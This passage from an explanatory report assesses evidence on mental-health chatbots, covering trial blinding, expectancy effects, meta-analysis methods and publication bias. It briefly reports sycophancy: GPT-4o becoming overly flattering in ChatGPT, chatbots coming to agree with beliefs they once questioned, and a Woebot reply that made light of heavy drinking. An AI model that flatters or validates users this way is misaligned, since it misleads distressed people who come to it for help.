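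This finding is a good reason not to dismiss a trial merely because participants rated themselves, but it is weaker evidence that their ratings are unbiased. A blinded clinician scores mostly what the patient reports, and the patient isn't blind, so the same bias could inflate both measures. Miguel's trials covered individual therapy, group therapy and guided self-help, all of which involve a human helper, so the finding may not carry over to a chatbot used alone.

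### Expectancy effects and the wish to please

People who expect to improve tend to improve more. The correlation between early expectations and later outcome was 0.18 in a meta-analysis of 81 groups of psychotherapy patients (12,722 people), cited in *Leveraging expectation effects to improve outcomes in the context of digital mental health interventions* (Schaeuffele, Haering and colleagues, 2026).

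Patients' expectations seem to predict outcomes in online treatment too. In *Association between expectations and clinical outcomes in online v. face-to-face therapy*, Pontén, Jonsjö and colleagues (2023) used the individual records of 491 patients from six trials that compared online with face-to-face treatment. They rescaled the scores so that the lowest in each trial was 0 and the highest was 1. On that scale, the most hopeful patient in a trial would finish with symptoms 0.27 lower than the least hopeful patient with the same starting score. The association was equally strong in both formats. But therapists guided all the online treatments, and the patients had social anxiety, tinnitus, health anxiety or chronic pain. Schaeuffele and colleagues list the role of expectations in chatbots as a question for future research.

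It is also unclear how much of the correlation is causal. Three of Pontén's six trials measured expectations in week two or halfway through treatment, when some patients would already have felt better and become hopeful as a result. Schaeuffele and colleagues cite a study of an online depression programme in which expectations later in treatment were associated with outcome but expectations at the start were not. Findings for online depression treatment are also mixed. *Optimizing expectations in an internet- and mobile-based intervention for depression*, a trial protocol, cites one study in which people with higher expectations responded later.

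Even if the correlation of 0.18 between expectations and outcomes were entirely causal, the bias would be modest. If a chatbot raised its users' expectations one standard deviation above the comparison group's, this would add 0.18 standard deviations to the measured effect. That is a large part of an effect of 0.4 but a small part of the 0.84 that Therabot achieved for anxiety. This estimate is rough because the correlation comes from people who all received treatment, so it doesn't capture the disappointment of people who know they are getting nothing.

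Investigators also can't assume that participants' initial expectations last. In *Induction of Efficacy Expectancies in an Ambulatory Smartphone-Based Digital Placebo Mental Health Intervention*, Stalujanis, Neufeld and colleagues (2021) gave 132 healthy students in Basel a placebo treatment. Every day for 20 days, the students watched a two-minute video that was either plain green or supposedly played an inaudible tone. The team told some of them that green light and such tones calm the brain. It falsely told others that software had compared their selfies and found their mood improving. Some got both stories and some got neither. Expectations fell over the 20 days, but they fell least among students who got both stories and, surprisingly, among those who got neither. The paper reports on expectations, not symptoms, so it doesn't show that hope alone makes people feel better. But the fake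 selfie results resemble a feature of some real products, such as Kai's weekly feedback.

Participants may also give the answers they think investigators want, which economists call a demand effect. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) tested for this in a trial that gave an AI therapy app to half of 1,964 distressed Mexican women. Before the trial, the women filled in a questionnaire that measures how much people like to present themselves favourably. If the women had been trying to please the investigators, the app should have appeared to work best among those with high scores, but its effect on mental health was somewhat smaller in that group.

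At the end, the team told a random fifth of the women that it expected the app to improve well-being, then repeated some of the questions. App users who heard this did not report better mental health than those who didn't. However, this second test was too imprecise to be reassuring. The interval for the extra change runs from an improvement of 0.50 points, nearly as large as the app's whole effect of 0.55, to a worsening of 0.84.

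### Who can be blinded, and how to check

| Who is kept unaware | When this is feasible | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | When both groups use a chatbot with the same name and appearance | People may recognise the style of a language model |
| Interviewers | In almost any trial | Participants let slip what they received, and they still know it themselves |
| Analysts | In any trial, until they open the usage records | The answers they analyse may already be biased |

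A trial that compares a chatbot with a leaflet or a waiting list cannot blind its participants. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms*, a 2026 review of ten trials, notes that participants readily recognise a chatbot because they interact with it directly. Blinding participants is realistic only when a trial compares two chatbots, or a chatbot with a sham version of it. Kuta and colleagues' comparison of ChatMind and ChatGPT could have been blind in principle if both programs had run behind the same plain screen with the same instructions.

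To check whether blinding held, investigators ask participants which version they think they had. For each group they can then calculate

$$B = \frac{\text{correct guesses} - \text{incorrect guesses}}{\text{all answers}}$$

which is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 0 if correct and incorrect guesses balance, and −1 if everyone guesses wrongly. The two groups' values need to be read together. If B is well above 0 in both, people could tell the versions apart. If it is positive in one group and equally negative in the other, both groups favoured the same answer, and their guesses had nothing to do with what they received.

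After the first few sessions and again at the end of the trial, investigators should ask participants which version of the chatbot they think they have. If the chatbot works, people who recover will conclude that they had the real one, so a correct guess at the end may reflect the benefit rather than a failure of blinding. Investigators should also allow "don't know" as an answer and ask participants the reason for their guess.

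The usual measure of expectations is the Credibility and Expectancy Questionnaire. Three of its six questions concern how logical and convincing the treatment seems, and the other three concern how much improvement the person expects. In a chatbot trial, people should answer it once after reading about both options but before randomisation, and again when they learn their assignment. Comparing the two sets of answers shows whether the assignment raised expectations in one group and lowered them in the other. A third measurement after the first conversation and a fourth midway through the trial would show how expectations change as people use the product.

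Correcting the trial's result for these later expectations would remove some of the chatbot's real benefit if people became hopeful because it was helping them. A better test would randomise the expectations too, by giving half of each group an enthusiastic description of their treatment and the other half a neutral one. Schaeuffele and colleagues are running a similar trial, in which some users of an online depression programme get phone calls meant to adjust their expectations and others get calls that only offer support.

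### The blinded Woebot trial

Woebot's makers have shown that a blinded comparison of two chatbots is practical. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 160 American adults to use one of two versions of Woebot for two weeks. A large language model wrote some of the replies in the version given to 81 people, and the other 79 got the rule-based version. Both versions had the same name and the same few functions, including an exercise for challenging negative thoughts and a gratitude journal. An outside research company recruited and assigned the participants, and neither the participants nor the statistician knew who had which version.

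In the generative version, software screened each message before it reached the model and each reply before it reached the user. The model's prompts included instructions not to diagnose, give medical advice or answer off-topic questions.

| | Generative | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the end (8–32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot after 3 days (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond at the end (1–5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
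| Problems that the chatbot summed up correctly, according to the user | 98% | 69% |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |

Campellone and colleagues report that 66% of the generative group correctly identified their version, compared with 34% of the rule-based group. If people had only two answers to choose from, the other 66% of the rule-based group wrongly guessed that they had the generative version. About two thirds of each group then gave the same answer, and Bang's blinding index (B) is 0.32 in the generative group and −0.32 in the rule-based group. In that case, the 66% figure is not evidence that blinding failed in the generative group, because people in both groups were equally likely to guess "generative". With groups this small, the study could have missed a real difference between them of up to about 15 percentage points.

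Both groups used a product with the same name and exercises, and probably had the same expectations, so the trial isolates what a language model adds to a scripted chatbot. Few chatbot trials can do that. In this one, the language model was much better at restating people's problems, but users didn't like the chatbot more or use it in more sessions.

The trial could not show whether the model helped anyone's depression or anxiety, because the investigators did not report symptoms as an outcome. Participants did not need to have symptoms to join. The trial had no follow-up after two weeks, and the investigators did not choose its size to detect a particular difference. By the sample-size formula for two groups, a trial with 80 people in each can reliably detect effects of about 0.44 standard deviations or larger, and a change in how one chatbot words its replies would probably have a smaller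 effect.

The team also reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke its rules, though one hungover user received the reply that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". No serious adverse events occurred, but there was little opportunity for one in two weeks with 81 users. Woebot Health paid for the trial and employed all 15 authors, and the data are confidential.

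### Satisfaction, empathy and therapeutic alliance

Researchers who have no result on symptoms often cite measures of how users felt about the chatbot. Satisfaction is the easiest of these to obtain and the least informative. In the Kai trial, most students in group therapy called the sessions helpful even though the group's anxiety rose.

Perceived empathy has a similar weakness. In the blinded Woebot trial, the generative version scored much higher on understanding people's problems, but users were no more satisfied with it and had no stronger bond with it at the end. If greater empathy did not even make users like the chatbot more, investigators have little reason to treat it as a sign that depression improved.

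The case for measuring therapeutic alliance is stronger, because it predicts improvement in human therapy. Alliance means that patient and therapist agree on the goals and tasks of treatment and share an emotional bond. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) measured it among Woebot users with a standard questionnaire, replacing "therapist" with "Woebot". The average bond was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.0 in a study of face-to-face CBT and 3.8 in one of group CBT. All five authors worked for Woebot's maker. Beatty and colleagues (2022) studied alliance with Wysa, another CBT chatbot, also on behalf of its developer. Campellone and colleagues cite both papers as evidence of bonds comparable to those with human therapists.

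The Woebot comparison favored the chatbot. Of 177,212 eligible users, only 36,070 answered the questionnaires within five days, and people who disliked Woebot had probably stopped using it by then. Woebot also asked the questions itself. Some individual answers are odd too. Users agreed most strongly that they and Woebot respected each other (4.2) and were fairly sure that it liked them (3.9), although a scripted chatbot cannot like anyone. They agreed least that the sessions had made it clearer how they might change (2.5). Darcy and colleagues did not test whether users with a stronger bond improved more.

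*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults who used a generative chatbot, and found that those with a stronger early alliance had better outcomes. The first author works for Slingshot AI, and the study had no comparison group. Schaeuffele and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a link between alliance and outcome in internet-based treatment, though in guided programmes the alliance may be with the human guide. In both cases, the link may arise because people who are starting to feel better warm to whatever they are using.

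The Therabot trial had a comparison group, but it can't show whether users' alliance with the chatbot affected their symptoms either. Its users reported an alliance similar to that of psychotherapy outpatients, according to The Mental Elf, the National Elf Service's mental health blog. People on the waiting list had no chatbot to form an alliance with, so the trial could not separate the effect of the alliance from that of everything else Therabot did. To test this, investigators would have to randomly assign people to a warmer or cooler version of the same chatbot, confirm that the alliance differs, and compare symptoms.

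### Better outcomes

A blinded clinical interview is the obvious addition to a questionnaire because it can establish whether someone still meets the criteria for a disorder, which a symptom score only suggests. The interviewer should not have supported the participant, should begin by asking them not to mention the treatment, and should afterwards record which group they think the participant was in. Interviews are expensive, but a trial could interview only a random sample of each group.

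Trials also need to state how large a benefit would matter to patients. Researchers usually estimate this by asking people whether they feel better and finding the change in score that corresponds to a "yes". The Therabot team used a standard of this kind for change in one person, a fall of 5 points on the PHQ-9. For the difference between two groups, Miguel and colleagues use a threshold of 0.24 standard deviations, which they call a rough indication. That is only 1.2 points if the standard deviation is 5.

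The two standards are easier to reconcile when investigators report how many people in each group improved by 5 points or more. Suppose that chatbot users improve by 6 points on average and the comparison group by 4, with a standard deviation of 5 in each. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 58% of the chatbot group and 42% of the comparison group improve by at least 5 points. About 16 more people in every 100 therefore improve noticeably with the chatbot, even though the average difference is only 2 points.

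Measuring daily functioning and later use of care can help protect against biased self-reports, because someone who answers a mood questionnaire more cheerfully without feeling better will not miss fewer days of work. This works only if the data come from employers' or clinics' records, since participants who report their own absences and appointments can skew those answers too.

### A six-month trial in Mexico

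The trial by Angelucci and colleagues comes closer to meeting this list than most. Between April and May 2025, they used Facebook and Instagram to recruit women aged 18 to 50 who had at least mild distress and did not have high incomes. Half got free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines a CBT-based AI chatbot with a mood diary and guided exercises. The other half formed a waiting-list comparison group and got access after six months. The investigators declared no financial interest in the app.

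Over six months, the app improved a combined index of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being by 0.29 standard deviations. Depression scores were about 1.5 points lower than in the waiting group, and 50% of app users had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the waiting group. The effect on depression (0.27 to 0.31) exceeded the 0.24 threshold for an effect large enough to matter, while the effect on anxiety (0.20) fell slightly short. About 82% of the women in each group answered the six-month survey.

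App users also slept about 10 minutes longer a night and missed 0.08 fewer days of work a week, a 16% reduction. In an unplanned analysis, the share in paid work was 3.1 percentage points higher among app users. Hours worked did not differ significantly.

Angelucci and colleagues argue that participants would find it hard to distort some of these outcomes, such as sleep, which the team calculated from reported bedtimes and waking times. Those times are harder to slant than answers about mood, but they are still self-reported, as are the work outcomes. The main exceptions were two timed tasks, in which the women counted zeros and named the colours of emotional words. The app had no significant effect on either task over the whole trial. The tasks may be poor measures of mental health, but without an effect on them, the evidence of benefit comes almost entirely from what the women reported.

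Use of Mindsurf in the app group fell from 82% in the first week to 10% by week 26, yet the index was still 0.25 standard deviations higher at six months. The investigators also randomly gave half of the app group three extra months of access, which increased use by 39% but brought no further improvement. They conclude that the women had learned habits that outlasted the app, and app users did report more breathing exercises, more regular sleep routines and more writing about their feelings. However, a bias in reporting could last just as long, because the women still knew which group they were in. The waiting list may also have contributed to the difference. In psychotherapy trials, the inflation from waiting lists is about 0.3, as large as the whole benefit here, though that figure may not apply to an app.

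The trial's registration, *Digital Mental Health Care* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), lists four primary outcomes, all self-report questionnaires. It also shows that the team originally planned for 4,000 women and six weeks of follow-up, and updated the entry in November 2025, about when the first women reached six months. According to the paper, the team amended its analysis plan before the final survey. Since the benefit had already appeared at one and two months, the later changes to the plan are unlikely to have created it.

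Angelucci and colleagues asked participants about actual visits to a therapist, whereas the Kai trial asked only about intentions. App users were 35% more likely than the waiting group to have seen a therapist in the past month, which is evidence against the worry that chatbots draw people away from therapy. The increase was concentrated among women who began with moderate or severe distress. The app may have made it easier for them to seek help, or shown them that they needed more than an app. The investigators estimate that therapy explained at most 5% of the app's apparent benefit to mental health.

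## What the pooled trials show, and how publication bias affects them

Single trials of chatbots have found anything from no effect (Rosie) to an effect size of 0.84 (Therabot, on anxiety), so people can find a trial to support almost any view. A meta-analysis combines many trials into one average. Recent meta-analyses put the average benefit for depression anywhere from 0.21 to 0.55, and their results differ on whether anxiety improves at all. Some of these differences come from arithmetic, but a harder problem is that nobody knows how many disappointing trials went unpublished.

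### How a meta-analysis weights trials

Sohn and colleagues pooled trials with as few as 17 participants and as many as 1,489. A plain average would count them all equally, so reviewers give more weight to the more precise trials. The usual method is a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial because the chatbots, participants and comparison groups vary. The weight of trial i and the pooled effect are

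$$w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}, \qquad \bar{g} = \frac{\sum w_i g_i}{\sum w_i}$$

where v is the trial's squared standard error and τ² is the variance of the true effects between trials.

Suppose a trial with 25 people per group finds an effect of 0.8, and one with 400 per group finds 0.1. Their squared standard errors are about 0.08 and 0.005. If the true effect were the same everywhere (τ² = 0), the small trial would get 6% of the weight and the pooled effect would be 0.14. If the true effect varied between trials with τ² = 0.10, the small trial would get 37% of the weight and the pooled effect would be 0.36. The extra weight is reasonable if the two trials studied different kinds of patient. But if small trials tend to exaggerate the effect, a random-effects model inflates the pooled effect more because it gives those trials more weight.

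Reviewers usually describe the variation between trials with I², the percentage of the observed variation that reflects real differences in effect and not chance:

$$I^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v}$$

Here v is the squared standard error of a typical trial. Sohn and colleagues report high I² values, 85% for depression and 94% for anxiety, but I² is a proportion, so it does not show how far apart the true effects are. If τ² is 0.04, I² is 80% when a typical trial has 200 people per group and 33% when it has 25 per group, even though the true effects vary by the same amount in both cases.

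A prediction interval is more useful because it gives the range in which the true effect of a new, similar trial is likely to fall:

$$\bar{g} \pm t \times \sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

SE is the standard error of the pooled effect, and t is a multiplier slightly above 1.96 that is larger when there are fewer trials. The confidence interval uses only SE, so it narrows towards zero as trials accumulate, but the prediction interval can't become narrower than the real variation in effects.

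*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.30 on symptoms of all kinds, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.59. The prediction interval was much wider, from −0.85 to 1.67. So generative chatbots probably help a little on average, but the next trial could find a very large benefit or a result well below zero.

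The published prediction interval has a small fault. Its midpoint is 0.41 instead of 0.30, possibly because it comes from a second analysis in the same paper that gave an average of 0.41. The formula above can be applied to the main analysis, which had a standard error of 0.14, a variance of 0.332 between trials and a further 0.039 between outcomes within a trial. With t at about 2.1, the result is

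$$0.30 \pm 2.1 \times \sqrt{0.332 + 0.039 + 0.14^2} \approx -1.0 \text{ to } 1.6$$

which is no more reassuring. If true effects follow a bell curve with this average and spread, about three in ten are below zero. That does not mean that three in ten chatbots harm their users. In most of the results that Zhang and colleagues pooled, the comparison group also received something, such as a nurse hotline, and a negative effect means only that the alternative did better.

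### What the reviews found

Sohn and colleagues pooled the most trials. Chatbots of all kinds had an average effect of 0.31 on depression (interval 0.17 to 0.46) and 0.28 on anxiety (0.05 to 0.51). Their published figures imply a prediction interval for depression of roughly −0.5 to 1.1. Most of these trials were at high risk of bias, and the average relies on self-reports from people who knew what they had received.

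Other reviews covered narrower groups of trials. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, compared nine studies of rule-based chatbots with six studies of chatbots built on language models. Two reviews from 2026 covered only chatbots that teach CBT. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* included 29 trials, and *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* included ten. The newest review, in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, covered 20 trials of generative chatbots. Yesil (2026) summarises it in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*. An older review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (2023),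 pooled 15 trials.

The table gives every result with the same sign, so that a positive number favours the chatbot. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Review | Trials pooled | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 review | 15, AI-based | 0.64 (0.17 to 1.12) | not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14, generative | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) |
| Du and colleagues | 9, rule-based | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
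| Du and colleagues | 6, language model | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |
| Sohn and colleagues | 39, all kinds | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) |
| Larger CBT review | 29, CBT | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) |
| Smaller CBT review | 10, CBT | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| Review summarised by Yesil | 20, generative | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |

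All of the depression estimates are positive, and most of the intervals exclude zero. The evidence on anxiety is less clear. The two CBT reviews' results for anxiety barely overlap, although the reviews addressed nearly the same question in the same year.

The reviews also don't show that generative chatbots work better than scripted ones. In Du's comparison, language models did better by 0.10 on depression (interval −0.57 to 0.75) and by 0.53 on anxiety (−0.26 to 1.31), and Sohn and colleagues also found no significant difference. Du's depression result rests on only three language-model studies, and its interval is compatible with a large advantage for either kind, so Yesil goes too far in concluding that simpler rule-based platforms achieve equivalent results.

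#### Severity and trial size

Sohn and colleagues found one significant pattern in who benefited. The effect on depression was 0.64 in clinical samples (0.20 to 1.09), 0.34 in people with milder symptoms (0.13 to 0.55), and 0.07 in people recruited without regard to symptoms (−0.01 to 0.15). They concluded that chatbots help more when depression is more severe.

The near-zero effect in nonclinical samples is credible because the interval is narrow and people who are not depressed have little room to improve, as in the Rosie trial.

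The figure for clinical samples is much less reliable, because "clinical" here covers many conditions besides depression. The ten clinical trials enrolled people with conditions including insomnia, diabetes, arthritis, irritable bowel syndrome, chronic pain, panic disorder and eating disorders. One tested a chatbot meant to improve smiling and speech in 20 people with Parkinson's disease. Only two recruited people for depression: the Therabot trial, which also took people with anxiety or eating problems, and a trial with 17 participants.

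All of the trials in clinical populations were also small, with 17 to 210 people, while the four largest trials in the review, with 700 to 1,489 people, were all in nonclinical populations. These data therefore can't show whether chatbots help more when symptoms are more severe or whether small trials exaggerate the benefit.

### Why the reviews disagree

Inclusion rules explain much of the difference between the reviews' results. The larger CBT review required participants to have at least mild symptoms, which excludes most of the trials in which Sohn and colleagues found almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues covered any negative mental state, so their 14 trials include ChatGPT answering questions before knee surgery, a chatbot for students nervous about speaking English, and a 20-minute conversation with the companion app Replika. An average across such different trials is hard to apply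 to someone seeking help for depression.

Reviewers also classify the same trial differently. Zhang and colleagues describe XiaoE, a Chinese chatbot for young adults with depressive symptoms, as generative, while Sohn and colleagues say it retrieves prepared replies. When a category has only a few trials, moving one in or out can change the pooled result.

A less visible source of disagreement is the spread by which reviewers divide the difference between groups. Sohn and colleagues used the spread of scores at the end of the trial. The larger CBT review worked from each group's change since the start, and the spread of changes is usually smaller than the spread of scores. If r is the correlation between a person's first and last scores, and the spread of scores stays the same, then

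$$s_{\text{change}} = s \times \sqrt{2(1 - r)}$$

When trials did not report the necessary data, the reviewers assumed a correlation of 0.85 between depression scores before and after treatment. The standard deviation of the changes is then 0.55 times that of the scores, so dividing by it makes the effect 1.8 times as large. For example, a difference of 2 points with a standard deviation of 5 goes from 0.40 to 0.73, though the benefit to patients is the same. For anxiety they assumed 0.67, which makes the effect 1.2 times as large. If these assumptions applied to every trial, the review's effects of 0.55 for depression and 0.26 for anxiety would shrink to about 0.30 and 0.21 on the scale that Sohn and colleagues used. The correction is rough, but it removes most of the apparent advantage of CBT chatbots. Another weakness of the review is that 16 of its 29 trials counted only people who completed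 the treatment.

The choice of statistical method matters most when a result is borderline. The standard confidence interval treats τ², the variance between trials, as known exactly, which makes the interval too narrow when trials are few and varied. The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method allows for that uncertainty by using a larger multiplier, from the t distribution, and basing the standard error on how widely the trial results scatter. For the 20 generative trials, it widened the interval for depression from between 0.02 and 0.41 to between −0.04 and 0.46, so the benefit was no longer statistically significant. The estimate stayed at 0.21, and the change in uncertainty is too small to support opposite conclusions about whether the chatbots work.

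Data extraction errors can matter as much as any of this. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials and reports an average benefit of 0.46 (interval −0.10 to 1.02), with a prediction interval from −0.58 to 1.50. When the reviewers left out the first Woebot trial, I² fell from 87% to 60%. This is odd, because that trial's published effect was 0.44, and removing a trial so close to the average should not make the rest look more alike. The reviewers may have entered the trial's standard errors as standard deviations, a common mistake that would turn 0.44 into an effect of about 3. Confirming this would require checking the extracted data.

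Estimates have also tended to fall since the 2023 review as larger trials have appeared. This often happens with new treatments, but the reviews differ in too many ways to establish a trend.

### Why the comparison group still matters

Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference in effect between trials whose control groups were put on a waiting list, given information or attention, or given another active treatment. For two reasons, a developer would be wrong to cite this as evidence that testing against a waiting list does no harm.

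The test had little power. If half of the 38 depression trials had used waiting lists and half had used something more active, the standard error of the difference between the halves would be about 0.14, given how scattered the results are. The analysis could then reliably detect only a difference of 0.4 or more, and waiting lists inflate effects in psychotherapy trials by only about 0.3. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem, with fewer trials. They estimated that passive comparison groups raised the effect by 0.20, but the interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.85.

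The other reason is that nobody assigned trials at random to a type of comparison group. If investigators who use active controls also tend to recruit sicker people or run longer trials, those features could raise the effect and hide the influence of the comparison group.

Du's results are easy to misread in a similar way. Rule-based chatbots significantly reduced depression compared with no treatment (0.29) but not compared with self-help books (0.24), and Du and colleagues conclude that chatbots are not superior to established alternatives. But the two estimates are almost equal, and the second is not significant because it is very imprecise, with an interval from −0.98 to 1.45.

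*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with university students, separated the two kinds of comparison. In three comparisons against no treatment or something undemanding, chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56). In two others, a chatbot called MYLO showed no reliable extra benefit for depression or anxiety over another conversational program. We would expect this if much of the benefit came from having something to talk to, but two comparisons are too few to establish that.

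### Publication bias

Selective publication inflates the average published effect even if every published trial is flawless, and the bias is worst among small trials. Suppose a chatbot's true effect is 0.2 and journals publish only statistically significant benefits. A trial with 35 people per group needs an observed effect of at least 0.47 to be significant. About 13% of such trials would reach that by chance, and their average published effect would be 0.59, three times the true effect. With 400 people per group, an observed effect of 0.14 is enough, 81% of trials would reach it, and the published average would be 0.22. Real journals are less strict, but the pattern is the same.

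The best evidence on publication bias in psychotherapy comes from grant records, which list trials before anyone knows their results. In *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment for Major Depressive Disorder?*, Driessen, Hollon and colleagues (2015) examined US National Institutes of Health grants for trials of therapy for depression. Of the 55 funded trials that began, 13 had never led to a publication, so the team asked those investigators for their data. Compared with control groups, therapy had an average effect size of 0.52 in the published trials and 0.20 in the unpublished ones. Combining them gave 0.39, a quarter lower than the estimate from published trials alone.

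A similar reduction would lower the average effect of chatbots on depression from 0.31 to about 0.23. The true reduction could be larger because companies testing their own products, unlike public funders, generally don't publish lists of the studies they fund. It could also be smaller, since many null results for chatbots have been published.

#### Funnel plots and Egger's test

Without a full list of trials, reviewers look for signs of missing ones. One way is to draw a funnel plot, in which each trial is a dot, with its effect on one axis and its standard error on the other. Large trials should cluster near the average and small ones should scatter widely on both sides, forming an upside-down funnel. If small trials with poor results are missing, one side of the wide end is empty.

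Egger's test puts a number on the lopsidedness by fitting a line through the trials, with more weight on the precise ones:

$$g_i = a + b \times SE_i$$

The slope b is close to zero if the average reported benefit is similar in small and large trials, and positive if it is bigger in small trials. The intercept a is the line's predicted effect for an extremely large trial.

Sohn and colleagues found significant asymmetry for depression (P = 0.002) but not for anxiety (P = 0.098). They warn that the test is less accurate when trials vary this much. The test also doesn't show why small trials report larger effects. Missing trials are one explanation, but the small trials in this review also enrolled more of the clinical patients, which alone could produce the asymmetry. Small trials may also have weaker methods. The depression result is therefore a good reason to suspect that 0.31 is too high,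 but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

A nonsignificant Egger's test is weak evidence against publication bias. Du and colleagues found no significant slope (P = .40) and concluded that publication bias was negligible. But their estimated slope was 1.59, which means that the expected effect in a trial with a standard error of 0.3 is about 0.32 larger than in one with a standard error of 0.1. The intercept was −0.008, so the fitted line predicts essentially no benefit in a very large trial. Both estimates are extremely uncertain, and 15 studies are too few to show whether publication bias is present.

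They also calculated that it would take 920 unpublished studies with no effect to overturn their result. This figure, known as a fail-safe N, is less reassuring than it seems. It assumes that the missing studies average exactly zero effect, when some could have found negative effects. It also concerns only whether the result stays statistically significant, which could happen even if the effect became too small to matter to patients.

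Zhang and colleagues used a selection model, which estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published and then reweights the trials. Significant results seemed to be about 3.5 times as likely to be published. The correction raised the average effect from 0.41 to 0.54, although correcting for a preference for positive results would normally lower it, and more than doubled the width of the interval. The team applied the model to 44 results from only 14 trials, many of them from the same participants, which is probably too little independent data for a reliable correction. The asymmetry is still a concern even though the corrected effect is not credible.

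### Outcome switching

Even when a trial is published, its disappointing results can stay hidden if investigators lead with whichever outcome improved most or leave one out. This is called outcome switching, or selective outcome reporting. It can happen without any intent to deceive, because a surprising improvement in stress, for example, looks like the interesting finding.

In a trial with 35 people per group and three uncorrelated outcomes that share the same true effect, reporting only the best outcome overstates the effect by about 0.85 standard errors on average, or 0.20 standard deviations. If the outcomes correlate at 0.75, as anxiety and depression questionnaires do, the excess is about 0.10. Because the excess is smaller in larger trials, outcome switching produces the same lopsided funnel plot as missing trials, and Egger's test can't distinguish between them.

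Trial registers can reveal unreported outcomes and trials because they record what investigators planned. The Kai entry, for example, lists an outcome that is missing from the paper's abstract and a second experiment, which may still be under way.

Registers can't list a trial that nobody registered, such as the first Woebot trial. If an entry gives the outcome as "mental health" without naming a questionnaire, investigators are still free to choose one. Registers also help only if reviewers search them. The larger CBT review searched nine databases of published work but no registers, and it excluded preprints. Sohn and colleagues excluded work that had not been peer reviewed. These rules keep out some poor studies, but they also make it harder to find failed trials that never reached a journal.

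Meta-analyses need registration for the same reason trials do. Reviewers who have seen the results can choose which trials to include and which subgroups to compare. Zhang and colleagues registered their protocol in September 2025, almost four months after submitting the paper. Their most striking finding was that chatbots offering company or emotional support had an average effect of 0.77, while those built for specific tasks had almost none (0.007). No public plan had specified this comparison, which covered 14 trials, beforehand. Du and colleagues did register in advance, but they later changed the inclusion criteria and added rule-based chatbots. Their only significant result for either kind of chatbot came from the rule-based ones. They disclosed the changes. Four of the five authors work for a technology company.

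## Whether a trial result applies to the product people use

A pooled average describes chatbots as they were when researchers tested them. Kuta and colleagues compared ChatMind with ChatGPT, recruiting participants between November 2024 and February 2025 and publishing the results in April 2026. By then, OpenAI was due to have withdrawn developers' access to GPT-4o, the main model that the ChatGPT group had used, according to news reports cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

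### What a trial tests

A randomised trial measures the effect of everything that the chatbot group received and the comparison group did not. That whole package is the tested product, and the language model is only one part of it.

| Part | What it does | How a change could alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes the replies | Replies may become wiser, blander or more flattering |
| System instructions | Hidden text that tells the model how to behave | The chatbot may start agreeing with beliefs it used to question |
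| Safety filters | Block or replace risky messages | Loose filters let harmful replies through, and strict ones cut off useful conversations |
| Memory | Carries information between conversations | Without it, users have to explain themselves again each time |
| Reminders | Bring people back | Without them, people may stop using the chatbot |
| Human backup | Reviews conversations and contacts users in danger | Without it, nobody may notice a crisis or a bad reply |

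Kai has all of these parts. Shoshani and colleagues describe separate components that detect emotions, work out what the user wants, hold open conversations and run prepared exercises. When Shoshani explained to HCPLive why students kept using Kai, she pointed to its memory, its unprompted check-ins and its place in a messaging app they already used. The trial did not test these features separately, so this is her interpretation. If she is right, dropping the check-ins could greatly reduce use even if the model stayed the same.

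The same model can also behave differently in two products. In 2025, GPT-4o became too agreeable and flattering in ChatGPT. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (2025) notes that this problem never appeared in the version that outside developers build on. ChatGPT and a therapy app based on GPT-4o might therefore have answered the same distressed person differently on the same day.

People in the same group of a trial may not all get the same model. Free ChatGPT accounts in Kuta's trial started with GPT-4o and switched to the smaller GPT-4o-mini when the user reached a message limit. The heaviest users were therefore the most likely to get the weaker model, and the team could not track how long anyone talked.

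Most papers on trials of generative AI don't identify the tested product well enough for others to repeat the trial. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (2026) found that only 23% of articles on such trials in medicine reported the product's version. Even those articles may have given only a name such as "GPT-4", which covers several versions that perform differently.

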